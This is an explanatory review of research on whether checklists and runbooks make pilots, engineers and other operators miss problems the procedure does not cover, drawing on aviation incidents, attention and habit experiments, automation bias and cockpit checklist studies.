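# Do Scripted Procedures Make Operators Less Alert to Problems Outside the Script?

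## What procedures do and what they leave out

A procedure, or script, is a sequence of steps written in advance for an operator to follow. Airline pilots use procedures to start engines, reactor operators use them to respond to alarms, and software engineers use them to restart failed servers. Procedures prevent many errors, but an operator who attends closely to the steps could become less likely to notice, understand or act on a problem that the steps don't mention. The question also applies to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, because an agent can follow the same written procedure as a person.

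The preflight inspection of a light aircraft is a simple example. The pilot walks around the aircraft with the manufacturer's checklist, moving the controls, draining a little fuel to look for water, and so on. On many Cessna models, the seats slide on tracks, and pins drop into holes in the track to hold the seat in place. The holes wear in a way that is easy to see, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has a directive about it. Hoffmann pointed out in *Going Beyond Preflight* (2011) that the manufacturer's list did not include checking the tracks for wear. A pilot could complete every item on that list correctly and still take off with a worn-out seat track.

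In another of Hoffmann's examples, from July 2002, the cabin of a Piper Warrior filled with smoke and flames in flight. The pilot landed on a highway with three passengers, all unhurt. During work on the interior, someone had removed a piece of plywood that kept the springs of the back seat off the battery terminals. A 1982 directive required the plywood. Lifting the seat would have shown that it was missing, but no one noticed during the annual or preflight inspections.

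Anyone who looked could have seen both faults, but the cases can't show whether the list contributed to the oversight. A pilot inspecting from memory might have checked the seat track, or might have missed it and forgotten to check the fuel too.

### Complete lists and samples

A checklist is a short procedure that lists items to verify. Software teams call their procedures runbooks. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, defines a runbook in *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023) as a documented process for achieving a specific outcome, and says the simplest runbook is a checklist. Either a person or a program can carry out a runbook. For "well understood events", AWS's *Runbook* advises starting with a manual process that works, then putting it into code and triggering it automatically. Incidents that nobody has diagnosed yet call for a separate document, the playbook,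 which AWS's *OPS07-BP04 Use playbooks to investigate issues* describes as a step-by-step guide to an investigation. This division depends on somebody realizing, possibly halfway through a runbook, that the event is not the well-understood one after all.

Procedures exist because people forget steps, lose track of the order when interrupted, and need to know what their colleagues are doing. Degani and Wiener (1990) write in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, that an airline checklist is meant to meet all three needs by helping pilots recall how to set up the aircraft, putting the work in sequence, and letting crew members check one another.

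Ockerman and Pritchett (2000), in *A Review and Reappraisal of Task Guidance*, use assembly and inspection to show that only some lists can be complete. Assembly instructions can include every action because the writer usually knows them all in advance. Nobody can list every fault an aircraft might develop, so the writer of an inspection list includes a sample of the most important items and relies on the inspector to stay alert for the rest.

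The FAA treats preflight lists the same way. Its *Airplane Flying Handbook* tells pilots to watch critical areas, such as the lines of rivets along the wing spars and the points where the wings attach, "in addition to items specified" in the aircraft's manual. The FAA pamphlet *Advanced Preflight* (2012) has owners review the maintenance history and write a list of additional items to use alongside the manufacturer's list, never instead of it. A second list covers more, but it will still leave things out. The FAA worries at least as much about pilots who neglect the lists they have. Its *General and Business Aviation Call to Action* (2025) named "complacency with checklists" among the reasons pilots miss maintenance faults and reminded them to follow the checklist.

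Even a checklist for setting switches, which could cover every switch, may cover only some of them. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines that flew the same Boeing 757. One had its crews check 50 items between engine start and takeoff, and the other had them check 13. The argument for a long list is that every setting matters and should be checked, but the argument against it is that pilots rush or skip long lists, especially on short routes, where they may run them up to ten times a day. One airline's DC-9 list had 81 items before takeoff, and its pilots told the researchers that checklist discipline was poor. Boeing's policy was to list only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and to leave out anything the aircraft's computer would flag.

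Crews also use the list for different purposes. At most of the airlines, pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then verified the critical items against the list. In the alternative method, one pilot reads out each item and the other sets the switch. Degani and Wiener saw a weakness in the second method because no one checks the settings again for slips.

### How a procedure can be wrong for the situation

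Ockerman and Pritchett judge a procedure by three attributes. Comprehensiveness is the range of situations, surroundings and equipment the procedure suits. Detail is how exactly each step specifies what to do. Accuracy is how well the steps produce the result the user wants.

It is easy to write a procedure with two of these three qualities: accuracy, comprehensiveness and detail. The one-step procedure "Inspect the aircraft" is accurate and comprehensive, but it doesn't help a beginner. An engine expert can write something accurate and detailed about the engine that leaves out the rest of the aircraft. Combining all three is harder because every added detail depends on some assumption about the surroundings, and the more situations a procedure has to cover, the more likely one of those assumptions is to fail.

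Procedures can also become outdated when equipment changes. After a Titan IVB rocket failed during the launch of a missile-warning satellite, investigators found that thermal wrapping around a connector had kept two stages from separating properly. The technicians had apparently followed their instructions, but those instructions were 21 years old and relied on drawings that omitted a requirement of the new separation system.

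Ockerman and Pritchett also cite two reviews from the nuclear industry. One implicated faulty procedures in 69% of almost 700 incidents. The other found a deficient procedure in almost 65% of the incidents that investigators had first put down to human failings. Both reviews started from incidents, so they don't show how often procedures are wrong on an ordinary day. Estimating that would require knowing a procedure's coverage, which is the share of the situations an operator meets for which it gives correct guidance.

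Overreliance, as Ockerman and Pritchett use the word, means carrying out a procedure that is wrong for the occasion. They describe four ways for this to happen (the software examples are invented):

- The procedure works, but its purpose differs from the operator's. An engineer who wants to preserve the traces of a break-in follows a runbook for restoring service quickly, and it wipes the disk.
- The purpose is right, but conditions fall outside the limits that the author assumed. A runbook for restarting a database takes for granted that a second copy is running, and today there isn't one.
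- The operator uses the procedure in the wrong way. An inspector carries out a sample list exactly, as if it were complete, and misses faults in plain view.
- A step is simply an error, and fails to do its job even under the conditions it was meant for. A cleanup command names the wrong folder.

The worn seat track is an off-script anomaly, meaning an observable problem that the procedure in use has no step for finding or handling. The Cessna checklist contained no errors, so correcting a step would not help. This is the same kind of case as the inspector who treats a sample as the whole.

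The word "observable" excludes many problems. In October 2023 an Airbus A321 lost parts of several cabin windows after taking off from London Stansted. A film crew's lights had softened and shrunk the acrylic panes the day before. The captain inspected the outside of the aircraft before departure and several engineers did their own checks, but none of them found a defect. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2024), learned of four earlier cases in which people noticed such damage before flight, and concluded that the damage in those cases was probably more obvious. If the Stansted panes looked nearly normal from the ground, no way of using a checklist would have prevented their loss.

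Under strict adherence, the operator does only what the current step directs, in the order given. This is often the right policy. In the Cessna 172 manual, the steps for restarting a failed engine begin with the actions that need a still-warm engine and take longest to work. A pilot who follows them exactly doesn't have to work out the order and can spend the time flying the aircraft and choosing a field to land in. Ockerman and Pritchett recommend this "lock-step" use where the procedure is comprehensive, detailed and accurate, and particularly where the worker is new to the task. Experienced workers can treat a procedure as guidance if the task tolerates some variation. They can then take off-script actions, which are deliberate actions that the current step does not direct.

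But someone has to judge whether the procedure fits the situation. Ockerman and Pritchett cite research that found workers often can't, and they suggest giving workers procedure context, which is information such as a procedure's purpose, reasons and limits of validity.

### What the author could not know

A procedure contains what its author knew when writing it. It can cover what to do now, what comes next, and what to check after each step, but not the present condition of the equipment or its surroundings. Ockerman and Pritchett stress that the worker must still assess that condition when starting a step, when finishing it, and when looking for signs that it worked.

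Even a conditional step covers only conditions its author thought of. An author who writes "if the aircraft has this transponder, go to page 47" already knows that the transponder matters, and relies on the person standing at the aircraft, who alone can see whether it has one.

Computerized procedures can also check some conditions automatically. On the Airbus A320, Degani and Wiener explain, a computer senses whether the crew has completed the critical items before takeoff and landing, and clears each completed item from the screen. An automated runbook can query a server before changing it. Both check only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

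An aircraft's systems can detect a problem without the crew noticing it. Degani and Wiener quote a pilot whose crew was leaving San Diego when the tower told them that a hatch appeared to be open. The cabin was not pressurizing. When the captain called up the computer's stored messages, the screen showed two open doors. The pilot had cleared that screen during a fire-warning test on the engine-start checklist, as trained, and had believed that any message that still applied would reappear automatically.

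### Noticing, interpreting, acting

"Alertness" covers several things that can fail separately. A pilot has to notice that the holes in the seat track have worn, and then interpret the wear as a sign that the seat may slip, not as normal aging. The pilot then has to act, by calling a mechanic or canceling the flight with passengers already waiting.

These three stages simplify a framework that a team developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from research in psychology and human factors. The framework has five functions: detecting and noticing, understanding and sensemaking, decision-making, action, and teamwork. Here, "acting" covers both decision-making and action, and teamwork can help or hurt at any stage. In slides on the framework, the NRC describes noticing as partly focusing on information "pertinent to present activities". When an operator is in the middle of a procedure,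 the current step largely determines what seems pertinent.

The stages matter for the arithmetic. An operator deals with an anomaly only by getting through all three, so the chance of success is the chance of noticing, times the chance of interpreting correctly what one has noticed, times the chance of acting on what one has understood. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Notices | Interprets | Acts | Deals with the anomaly |
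|---|---|---|---|---|
| No script | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Script weakens every stage | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Script helps noticing, discourages acting | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% |

In the second row, three losses of ten points each cut the operator's overall success by about 30%. A researcher who measured only noticing would record a fall from 90% to 80% and think it modest. In the last row, the script frees some attention, and the operator notices more but does less about it. A researcher who measured only outcomes would report a small loss and miss both effects.

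### What would count as evidence

Real accidents seldom show the effect of a script separately from other factors. In February 2014, the two pilots of an ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, moved the controls in opposite directions during a descent into Sydney and seriously damaged the tail. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, inadvertent pitch disconnect, and continued operation with serious damage* (2019) reports that the aircraft then made 13 more flights in five days. Pilots and engineers did their routine walk-around inspections and saw nothing wrong, although a photograph taken after the first maintenance check shows the tailplane at an odd angle to the wings.

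The engineers who examined the aircraft after the damaging flight had a job card that called for a visual inspection of the tail surfaces, but they skipped that step, so the trouble did not begin with something missing from the list. The discovery began when the captain, who suspected damage from birds, checked the aircraft and found only a deformed fairing on the fin, the aviation news site FlightGlobal reported. An engineer who went up on a lift to look at the fairing saw the structural damage on top of the tailplane.

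A proper test would give comparable operators the same anomaly and vary only the script. One version compares operators with and without a procedure, as Ockerman and Pritchett (1998) did with pilots in *Preliminary investigation of wearable computers for task guidance in aircraft inspection*. Another gives everyone the procedure and asks some to follow it strictly and others to use it flexibly. The first version helps a team decide whether to write a runbook, and the second helps a team that already has one decide how much latitude to allow. In either version, researchers usually need to plant the anomaly so they know that it was there and that an operator could have seen it.

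Experience is the obvious confounder. If newcomers follow procedures strictly and veterans use them flexibly, as Ockerman and Pritchett advise, a survey of ordinary workplaces would find that strict followers miss more problems, and some or all of that gap would come from their inexperience. Randomly assigning operators to conditions removes this confounder. Researchers should also score the items on the list, since a script that makes operators miss one off-script anomaly in twenty may still be worth having if it prevents several omissions.

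## Why a script might narrow attention, and why it might free it

Psychologists have described four ways in which a checklist could make a pilot more likely to miss a worn seat track. The pilot may be too absorbed in one task to see other things, may stick with a familiar method, may leave the checking to a machine, or may feel that following the rules is enough. Psychologists have also suggested that a checklist could help, because a pilot who doesn't have to remember the steps has more attention to spare.

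The experiments behind these accounts used basketball videos, water jars, chess boards and lung scans. They studied attention and habit, and none compared people following a written procedure with people working without one. Applying their results to checklists and runbooks is therefore an inference.

### Inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) is the famous demonstration. Viewers watched a video of two teams of three people, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs, and counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the game. Afterward the researchers asked four increasingly specific questions, from whether the viewer had noticed anything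 unusual to whether a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) had walked across the screen.

Of 192 viewers, 46% missed the visitor. Half of the viewers had watched a version made by overlaying separate recordings, so that the players seemed to pass through each other. Among those who watched ordinary footage, 33% missed the visitor. Another twelve viewers watched a version in which a gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of them didn't notice it.

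Viewers could do the assigned counting well and still see the gorilla. The correlation between noticing it and miscounting was only 0.15, although Simons and Chabris had already excluded people who lost count altogether.

Among viewers following the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those following the white team. Simons and Chabris concluded that people more readily notice unexpected things that resemble what they are watching, or possibly things that don't resemble what they are trying to ignore. If the same holds for inspections, a mechanic checking rivets for cracks might well spot a crack in a nearby bracket but fail to notice that a piece of plywood is gone. And an operator whose procedure requires ignoring a certain alarm could be slow to notice a new fault that sounds similar.

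Adding the missed item to the list may not widen operators' attention either. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel he made for viewers who expected the gorilla. They watched for it so closely that they overlooked other unexpected events.

Experts also miss things they aren't looking for. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each scan had about ten, and the last also had an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where Wolfe worked, 83% of the radiologists missed the gorilla, and most of those had looked directly at it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), Robson and Tangen put a gorilla into a fingerprint-matching task and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large one. They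 interpret this mostly as a sign of skill, since the analysts had learned to filter out what didn't matter to the match.

That interpretation is a good reason not to apply the gorilla percentages to aircraft or servers. Ignoring a gorilla in a fingerprint does no harm, whereas an off-script anomaly is by definition a problem. Some medical experiments are closer to the operators' situation. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of radiologists, in which some of the unexpected objects were real abnormalities, such as a large breast mass. The review also cautions that radiologists miss things for reasons other than inattentional blindness. For example, finding one abnormality in an image can make them less likely to notice another.

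Researchers also dispute how much viewers who "missed" something had really missed. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, ran five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In one of them, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and on the fourth round a red line appeared to the left or right. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these people about the line and made them choose a side, and 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from pure guessing. That result would be expected if about 27% of them knew the side and the rest guessed, although Nartker and colleagues prefer to treat awareness as a matter of degree.

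They also measured how reluctant people were to say yes, by putting the question to some people who had been shown no extra object. In the last experiment, 71% of those shown one said they noticed something, as did about 7% of those shown none. Signal detection theory, the standard way of separating perception from willingness to report, converts each rate into a z-score, its position on a bell curve. Here the scores are 0.55 and −1.45. The difference between them, 2.0, measures how well people could tell whether an extra object had appeared. Their average with the sign reversed, 0.45, measures bias. Zero would mean no preference between the two answers, and a positive number means people leaned toward "no".

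Nartker and colleagues suggest that people may hold back because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, or because they worry that mentioning it will make them look as if they weren't doing their task. An operator halfway through a procedure could have both worries. Specific questions don't always overcome this reluctance. In the basketball study, only one viewer who said no to "anything unusual?" mentioned the visitor in answer to a later question. Requiring everyone to choose between two answers revealed more.

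### Mental set

An operator can see everything in front of them and still fail to consider that the procedure is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to stick with a familiar method mental set, or *Einstellung*. The classic demonstration is a series of arithmetic problems that Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give one of them. Three jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar, and then fill the smallest jar twice:

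127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins's volunteers solved several problems with this recipe. Then they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, with a target of 20. The recipe works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it's much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Many people used the long method anyway. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* includes another problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Here the recipe fails (76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42), but 28 − 3 works. Many of Luchins's volunteers said a problem of this kind was impossible, while people who had never practiced the recipe solved it quickly.

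In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) randomly assigned 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems that required the long recipe. The students then did two problems that either method could solve, followed by one that only the short method could solve.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems where either worked | Solved the problem where only the short method worked |
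|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

Students who used the long recipe in the middle column still got the right answer and lost only a little time, so that column is less alarming than it looks. The right-hand column is closer to an off-script anomaly, because the recipe fails there. Up to ten practice problems did little or no harm in that column, and most of the harm came at 20 and 40. The groups had only about 14 students each, so the individual percentages are rough. Practice also made students faster. Those who did 40 problems solved their last one in about 18 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for those who did only one.

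Encountering a problem the recipe couldn't solve seems to have broken the habit for some students. Before that problem, about 30% of all students used the short method on both problems that allowed a choice. Afterward, 54% did so on two more such problems.

Mental set also affects experts. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an experiment in which strong chess players had to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to win. One was a well-known five-move sequence called smothered mate, and the other was a less familiar three-move sequence. No Candidate Master, a player three standard deviations above average, found the three-move win, but 18 percent of Masters and half of International Masters did. When the researchers moved one piece so that smothered mate no longer worked, all of these players found the shorter win. Only players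 about three standard deviations weaker did as badly on this second board as these players had on the first, and someone that much weaker would almost never beat them in an ordinary game.

In a 2008 study, the same researchers recorded where players looked. After finding smothered mate, the players said they were searching for something faster, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in smothered mate. The study was small; Bilalić and McLeod report that five players looked at the two-solution board. Still, it gives a reason to doubt a runbook that ends with "and check for anything else unusual", because an engineer could sincerely believe they were checking while looking again at the same dashboards. Warnings may not help much. In a 1950 abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and Luchins wrote that most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the set had been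 ineffective.

People are more likely to look for an alternative when the familiar method clearly fails. Bilalić and McLeod cite experiments by Sheridan and Reingold with 17 expert and 17 novice chess players. When the familiar sequence was good but second best, players rarely looked at the squares that would have led them to the better one. When it was an obvious blunder, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. For operators, the most dangerous anomalies could be those that leave the procedure apparently working. Suppose a server crashes every night and the runbook says to restart it. Because the restart works each time, nobody looks for the memory leak causing the crashes. A failed restart would have led someone to investigate.

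It isn't obvious how much of this carries over to written procedures. The chess players' habit came from years of play, and someone opening a runbook for the first time has no such habit. But Bilalić and colleagues think the trouble begins when a person recognizes a situation as familiar, because their knowledge of how to deal with it then directs their attention to whatever fits. A runbook titled "Database connection failure" could have a similar effect on a newcomer, who would read a diagnosis before examining the problem.

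### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from an automated aid (an error of commission) or to miss a problem the aid doesn't flag (an error of omission). Complacency is a related failure, where the operator checks the automation too little.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. They found automation bias in both individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. They also argue that attention plays a central part in both problems, so their account overlaps with inattentional blindness.

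If an automated runbook runs six checks on a server and displays six green ticks, the engineer might conclude that the server is healthy even though the fault is somewhere nobody thought to check. A paper checklist is less likely to mislead the engineer this way, because they did the six checks themselves and know what they were. Automation bias should therefore matter most when software carries out or monitors the steps, as with automated cockpit checklists.

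That makes the engineer's error one of omission. Much of the newer research on AI advice counts errors of commission, which are easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, describes the usual method: a person makes a correct judgment, sees wrong advice from a machine, and changes the answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. It found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

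So people don't simply defer to machines, at least when a machine's output openly contradicts a judgment they have already made. An unlisted fault produces no such contradiction, because the software displays nothing about it and the engineer may not have formed an opinion to compare with the green ticks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. Engineers will presumably depart from a runbook less often if they have to fill in a form and wake a manager to do it. Confidence probably matters too. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier research in which people followed automation when they trusted it more than themselves, which suggests that a new engineer would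 depend on the runbook more than a veteran. It found conflicting evidence on the effect of time pressure.

### Responsibility

An engineer can notice and understand a problem and still not act on it, partly because following the runbook is easier to defend. If the system fails after an engineer followed the runbook, the blame may pass to whoever wrote it, whereas an engineer who stopped to investigate a harmless message has to answer for the extra hour of downtime.

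A small calculation shows how this could change behavior without changing what anybody sees. Suppose an engineer notices an odd message and thinks there is a 10% chance that it's serious. Stopping for a false alarm costs the engineer 3 points of blame. Carrying on past a serious problem costs 50 points without a runbook, but only 10 with one, because the runbook said to carry on. (All of these numbers are invented.)

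| | Expected blame for stopping | Expected blame for carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runbook | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Stop |
| Runbook | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Carry on |

More generally, if the engineer's penalty is *C* for a false alarm and *B* for a missed problem, an engineer who wants to avoid blame stops when the chance of a serious problem exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). That threshold is about 6% without the runbook and 23% with it. The runbook's protection against blame could also discourage engineers from looking for problems, since someone who expects to carry on regardless gains little from finding out more.

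This account has less evidence behind it than the others. Simons and Chabris's viewers were mostly undergraduates, some of whom took part in return for a large candy bar, and they faced no discipline for missing the gorilla. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Nartker and colleagues suggested that people may worry about seeming not to have done the task, which would also fit. But neither is a test of whether following a procedure makes people feel safe from blame.

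The incentive also depends on the organization. If managers judge people by outcomes, following the runbook protects them less. And a procedure can make it safer to speak up, because a junior technician whose instructions include "stop if anything looks wrong" has written permission to delay a senior colleague.

### Freed attention

A script spares operators much of the work of remembering the steps and their order. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* summarizes perceptual load theory, according to which the demands of the main task determine how much capacity is left for anything else. If the script makes the main task easier, operators should notice more.

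The gorilla experiment also supports this. Half of Simons and Chabris's viewers kept a single count of passes, while the others counted bounce passes and aerial passes separately. The unexpected figure was noticed by 64% of those keeping one count and 45% of those keeping two. Most of this difference came from the transparent videos, where the figures were 56% and 27%. In the ordinary footage they were 71% and 62%, a difference that could be chance. A script might likewise help mainly when the anomaly is hard to see.

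An earlier experiment by Neisser and Dube, which Simons and Chabris describe, suggests that familiarity with a task also helps people notice unexpected events. Only 6 of 28 people (21%) noticed a woman with an umbrella while following a ball game for the first time, compared with 48% of people who had done two practice rounds.

Eye movements suggest one way a mental burden interferes with inspection. Savage, Potter and Tatler (2018) had people search a display, some of them under a heavier mental load. Those under the heavier load looked at each spot for longer and more often went back to objects they had already examined. A mechanic silently reciting the remaining checklist items might inspect an engine similarly.

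But using a script takes attention too. The operator has to look away from the equipment to read it and to find the right line again after an interruption. A long, badly organized list could easily take up more attention than it saves.

People also may not use spare attention to question what they're doing. According to some theories of skill, practice eventually makes a method automatic and leaves the mind free to reflect on it. If so, the water-jar students should have become less flexible at first and then recovered. Crooks and McNeil looked for that recovery and found no sign of it in up to 40 problems. Their result seems to conflict with the umbrella experiment, where practice helped, but people in that experiment only had to notice the woman, while the students had to think of a new method. A familiar routine may make people better at noticing anomalies but worse at realizing that an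 anomaly calls for a different approach.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

All five accounts could be true at once, for different people or at different stages of the same incident. But they lead to different predictions about which anomalies a script makes operators more likely to miss, and about what would help.

| Account | Effect of the script | Change that should help most |
|---|---|---|
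| Inattentional blindness | Operators miss things unlike the listed items | Time to look around with no step to complete |
| Mental set | Operators miss problems that leave the steps apparently working | Less repetition of the same procedure |
| Automation bias | Operators miss what the software didn't flag | Looking at the equipment before seeing the software's result |
| Responsibility | Operators notice doubtful signs but carry on | Less blame for false alarms, more for ignoring warnings |
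| Freed attention | Operators notice more, especially when the work is demanding | A script that is easier to use |

The accounts conflict most directly over the effect of repetition. If mental set is the main influence, operators should handle anomalies worse the more often they have run the same procedure. If freed attention matters more, they should handle anomalies better as the steps become easy. Both effects could occur together, so researchers would need to score noticing and interpreting separately.

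Questioning operators afterward could help distinguish blindness from a reluctance to act. Operators who never noticed a leaking pipe should do only slightly better than chance at picking out which pipe was leaking. Operators who noticed it and kept quiet should choose correctly, and changing who gets blamed should make more of them speak up. To isolate automation bias, researchers could give two groups the same list of checks, one on paper and the other run by software. If the software group misses more unlisted faults, the list alone can't account for the difference.

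It is not obvious whether operators notice more with a script or without one. In Neisser's studies, everyone who watched the video without a task saw the umbrella woman, but a pilot without a checklist still has to inspect the aircraft and remember what to inspect. If remembering takes more attention than reading, the pilot with the list should notice more outside it, and the advantage should grow with the number of things to remember. The pilot working from memory should notice more if the list absorbs more attention than it saves.

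## Experiments with pilots

In 1998, Ockerman and Pritchett published the most direct test of whether pilots with a checklist check less outside it, an experiment on preflight inspection. A third of the pilots inspected a light aircraft from memory, as private pilots often do. The others wore a small voice-controlled computer that presented the manufacturer's checklist. The checklist wasn't very detailed and left out some parts of the aircraft, so pilots had to go beyond it to inspect everything.

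The pilots with the computer made few or no checks beyond the list. Nine of the ten said afterward that they had inspected the aircraft differently from usual. One pilot commented that it was "easier to follow the system than to think about what normally is done".

These pilots already had their own ways of inspecting an aircraft, but for most of them the computer seems to have replaced those habits. This differs from missing a gorilla in plain view, because a pilot who never bends down to look at the seat track never has the wear in view. It resembles automation bias, but the computer had no sensors and displayed nothing about the aircraft's condition, so it apparently had this effect just by displaying the next step.

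But the experiment was very small. If ten pilots made up two thirds of the group, only about five worked from memory, and Ockerman and Pritchett found few statistically significant differences. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four of the five pilots working from memory (80%) had spotted a worn seat track, compared with four of the ten using the computer (40%). Even if the computer made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favor of memory about 18% of the time.

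Making fewer extra checks also isn't the same as finding fewer faults, since the extra checks might seldom turn anything up.

It's also unclear how much of the change came from the list. The pilots who had the list were also wearing an unfamiliar device and talking to it. Some may have followed the list closely because they thought the researchers wanted to see how well it worked. A group with the same list on paper would have helped separate these explanations.

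Following a list more closely can improve the work. Ockerman and Pritchett describe a trial with military jets in which inspectors did better with repair instructions on a wearable computer than with the same kind of information on paper, because they followed the directions more closely and the directions were thorough and suited the job. In another study they cite, airline pilots were faster and more accurate with electronic procedures than with paper ones. A computer can also keep the worker's place during an interruption and show skipped steps again later, and the preflight experiment gave early signs that this prevents some memory lapses.

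The preflight pilots may have responded to their computer much as the jet inspectors did. Unlike the inspectors' instructions, though, the preflight list covered only part of the job.

### Showing where a step belongs

A small screen could narrow an inspection by hiding the rest of the procedure. Ockerman and Pritchett describe an experiment in which people folded origami from either a book or instructions on a head-mounted display. The book group finished significantly faster, with about equal accuracy. The book had all the steps on one page, while the display showed one step per screen. People using the book looked ahead to see what the current fold was for. In the display group, the only person who had done origami before kept going to the next screen to see how the paper should end up.

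Ockerman and Pritchett tested a remedy for this in *Improving performance on procedural tasks through presentation of locational procedure context* (2004). Pilots again used a wearable computer to inspect a light aircraft, and the researchers tested whether showing where each step belonged in the larger procedure would improve the inspections. It did on one measure but not on another, which could mean a real but limited benefit, or chance.

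They also found some evidence that the medium used to present the procedure made no difference. If so, the computer's novelty is a less likely explanation for the narrow inspections in 1998, and a paper list could have the same effect. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, unless the experiment was large enough to detect one.

A pilot who knows that the current step is number 12 of 30 would still not know what the list leaves out. A diagram of the aircraft with the listed items marked on it might help more, because the pilot could see which areas had no marks.

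Landry (2004), in *Supporting Pilot Procedure Following in Nominal and Off-nominal Situations*, tested displays meant to help pilots follow a procedure and understand why, when and how to deviate from it. The added context reduced errors in following procedures and improved the pilots' awareness of their situation. Pilots wanted to know when someone was not complying with a procedure, and they could detect it, but they had much more trouble interpreting the noncompliance and working out what it would lead to.

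Landry also found that pilots tried to use information from a procedure even when the situation was clearly outside its scope, which counts against the idea that people will set a procedure aside once it obviously doesn't fit. This wasn't necessarily foolish, since the nearest procedure may contain the best information available when none covers the situation. Landry recommended designing procedures and displays with these situations in mind, since people will use them there anyway.

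### Checklists that tick off their own items

In the winter of 1990, researchers at NASA tested cockpit checklists that did some of the checking automatically, unlike the wearable computer, which left it all to the pilot. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) compared two electronic designs with a paper checklist in a simulated airliner. Twelve crews from one airline each flew a trip of four short legs, with four crews using each type of checklist.

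With the manual version, a pilot touched each item on a screen to say it was done, and the computer then checked whether it was. With the automatic version, the computer marked completed items in green without waiting for the pilot. The pilot had to deal only with unfinished items and those the computer couldn't sense. The computer could sense about 70% of the items.

Shortly after the last takeoff, an engine-fire warning came on for nine seconds. The engine temperatures showed no sign of a fire, but both engines had lost performance, and the right one was producing very little thrust. The researchers counted shutting down the left engine as an error, because that would leave the crew depending on the worse engine. Half of the twelve crews made this error, though all twelve landed safely.

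| Checklist | The pilot's part | Crews that shut down the left engine |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Read and check every item | 1 of 4 |
| Manual electronic | Touch every item, which the computer then verifies | 2 of 4 |
| Automatic electronic | Deal with items the computer hasn't marked as complete | 3 of 4 |

The split in errors between the two electronic versions relies on Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which gives shutdown rates of 25% with paper checklists and 75% with automatic sensing. The magazine doesn't name the experiment, but its figures are consistent with this one, in which five of the eight crews with electronic checklists made the error.

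The three rows are in the order expected from automation bias, and the crews that kept both engines running also discussed more information about the aircraft's condition. But twelve crews are too few for this to be strong evidence. If six of them were going to make the error whichever checklist they used, there would be about a 27% chance that at most one of the six was a paper crew.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, thought that the automatic design encouraged crews to rely on the checklist's indication of the aircraft's state when they should have checked the aircraft's own instruments. They had the same worry about crews who carried out steps from memory. They concluded that both practices, which make a procedure more automatic, discourage crews from gathering information.

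This seems to conflict with the preflight experiment, where working from memory was the alternative to overreliance, but working from memory meant something different there. The preflight pilots who worked from memory used their own routines for looking over an aircraft. In an engine emergency, a crew working from memory carries out memorized steps, which are still a script. Taking away the card may only make the crew perform those steps faster.

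The automatic checklist had advantages too. Crews using it finished the checklist after engine start significantly faster than the others. An experienced pilot who watched every flight from inside the cockpit rated their communication and decision-making highest, at an average of 4.3 out of 5, compared with about 3.8 for crews using the manual version and 3.9 for those using paper. They also got the highest ratings for managing their workload.

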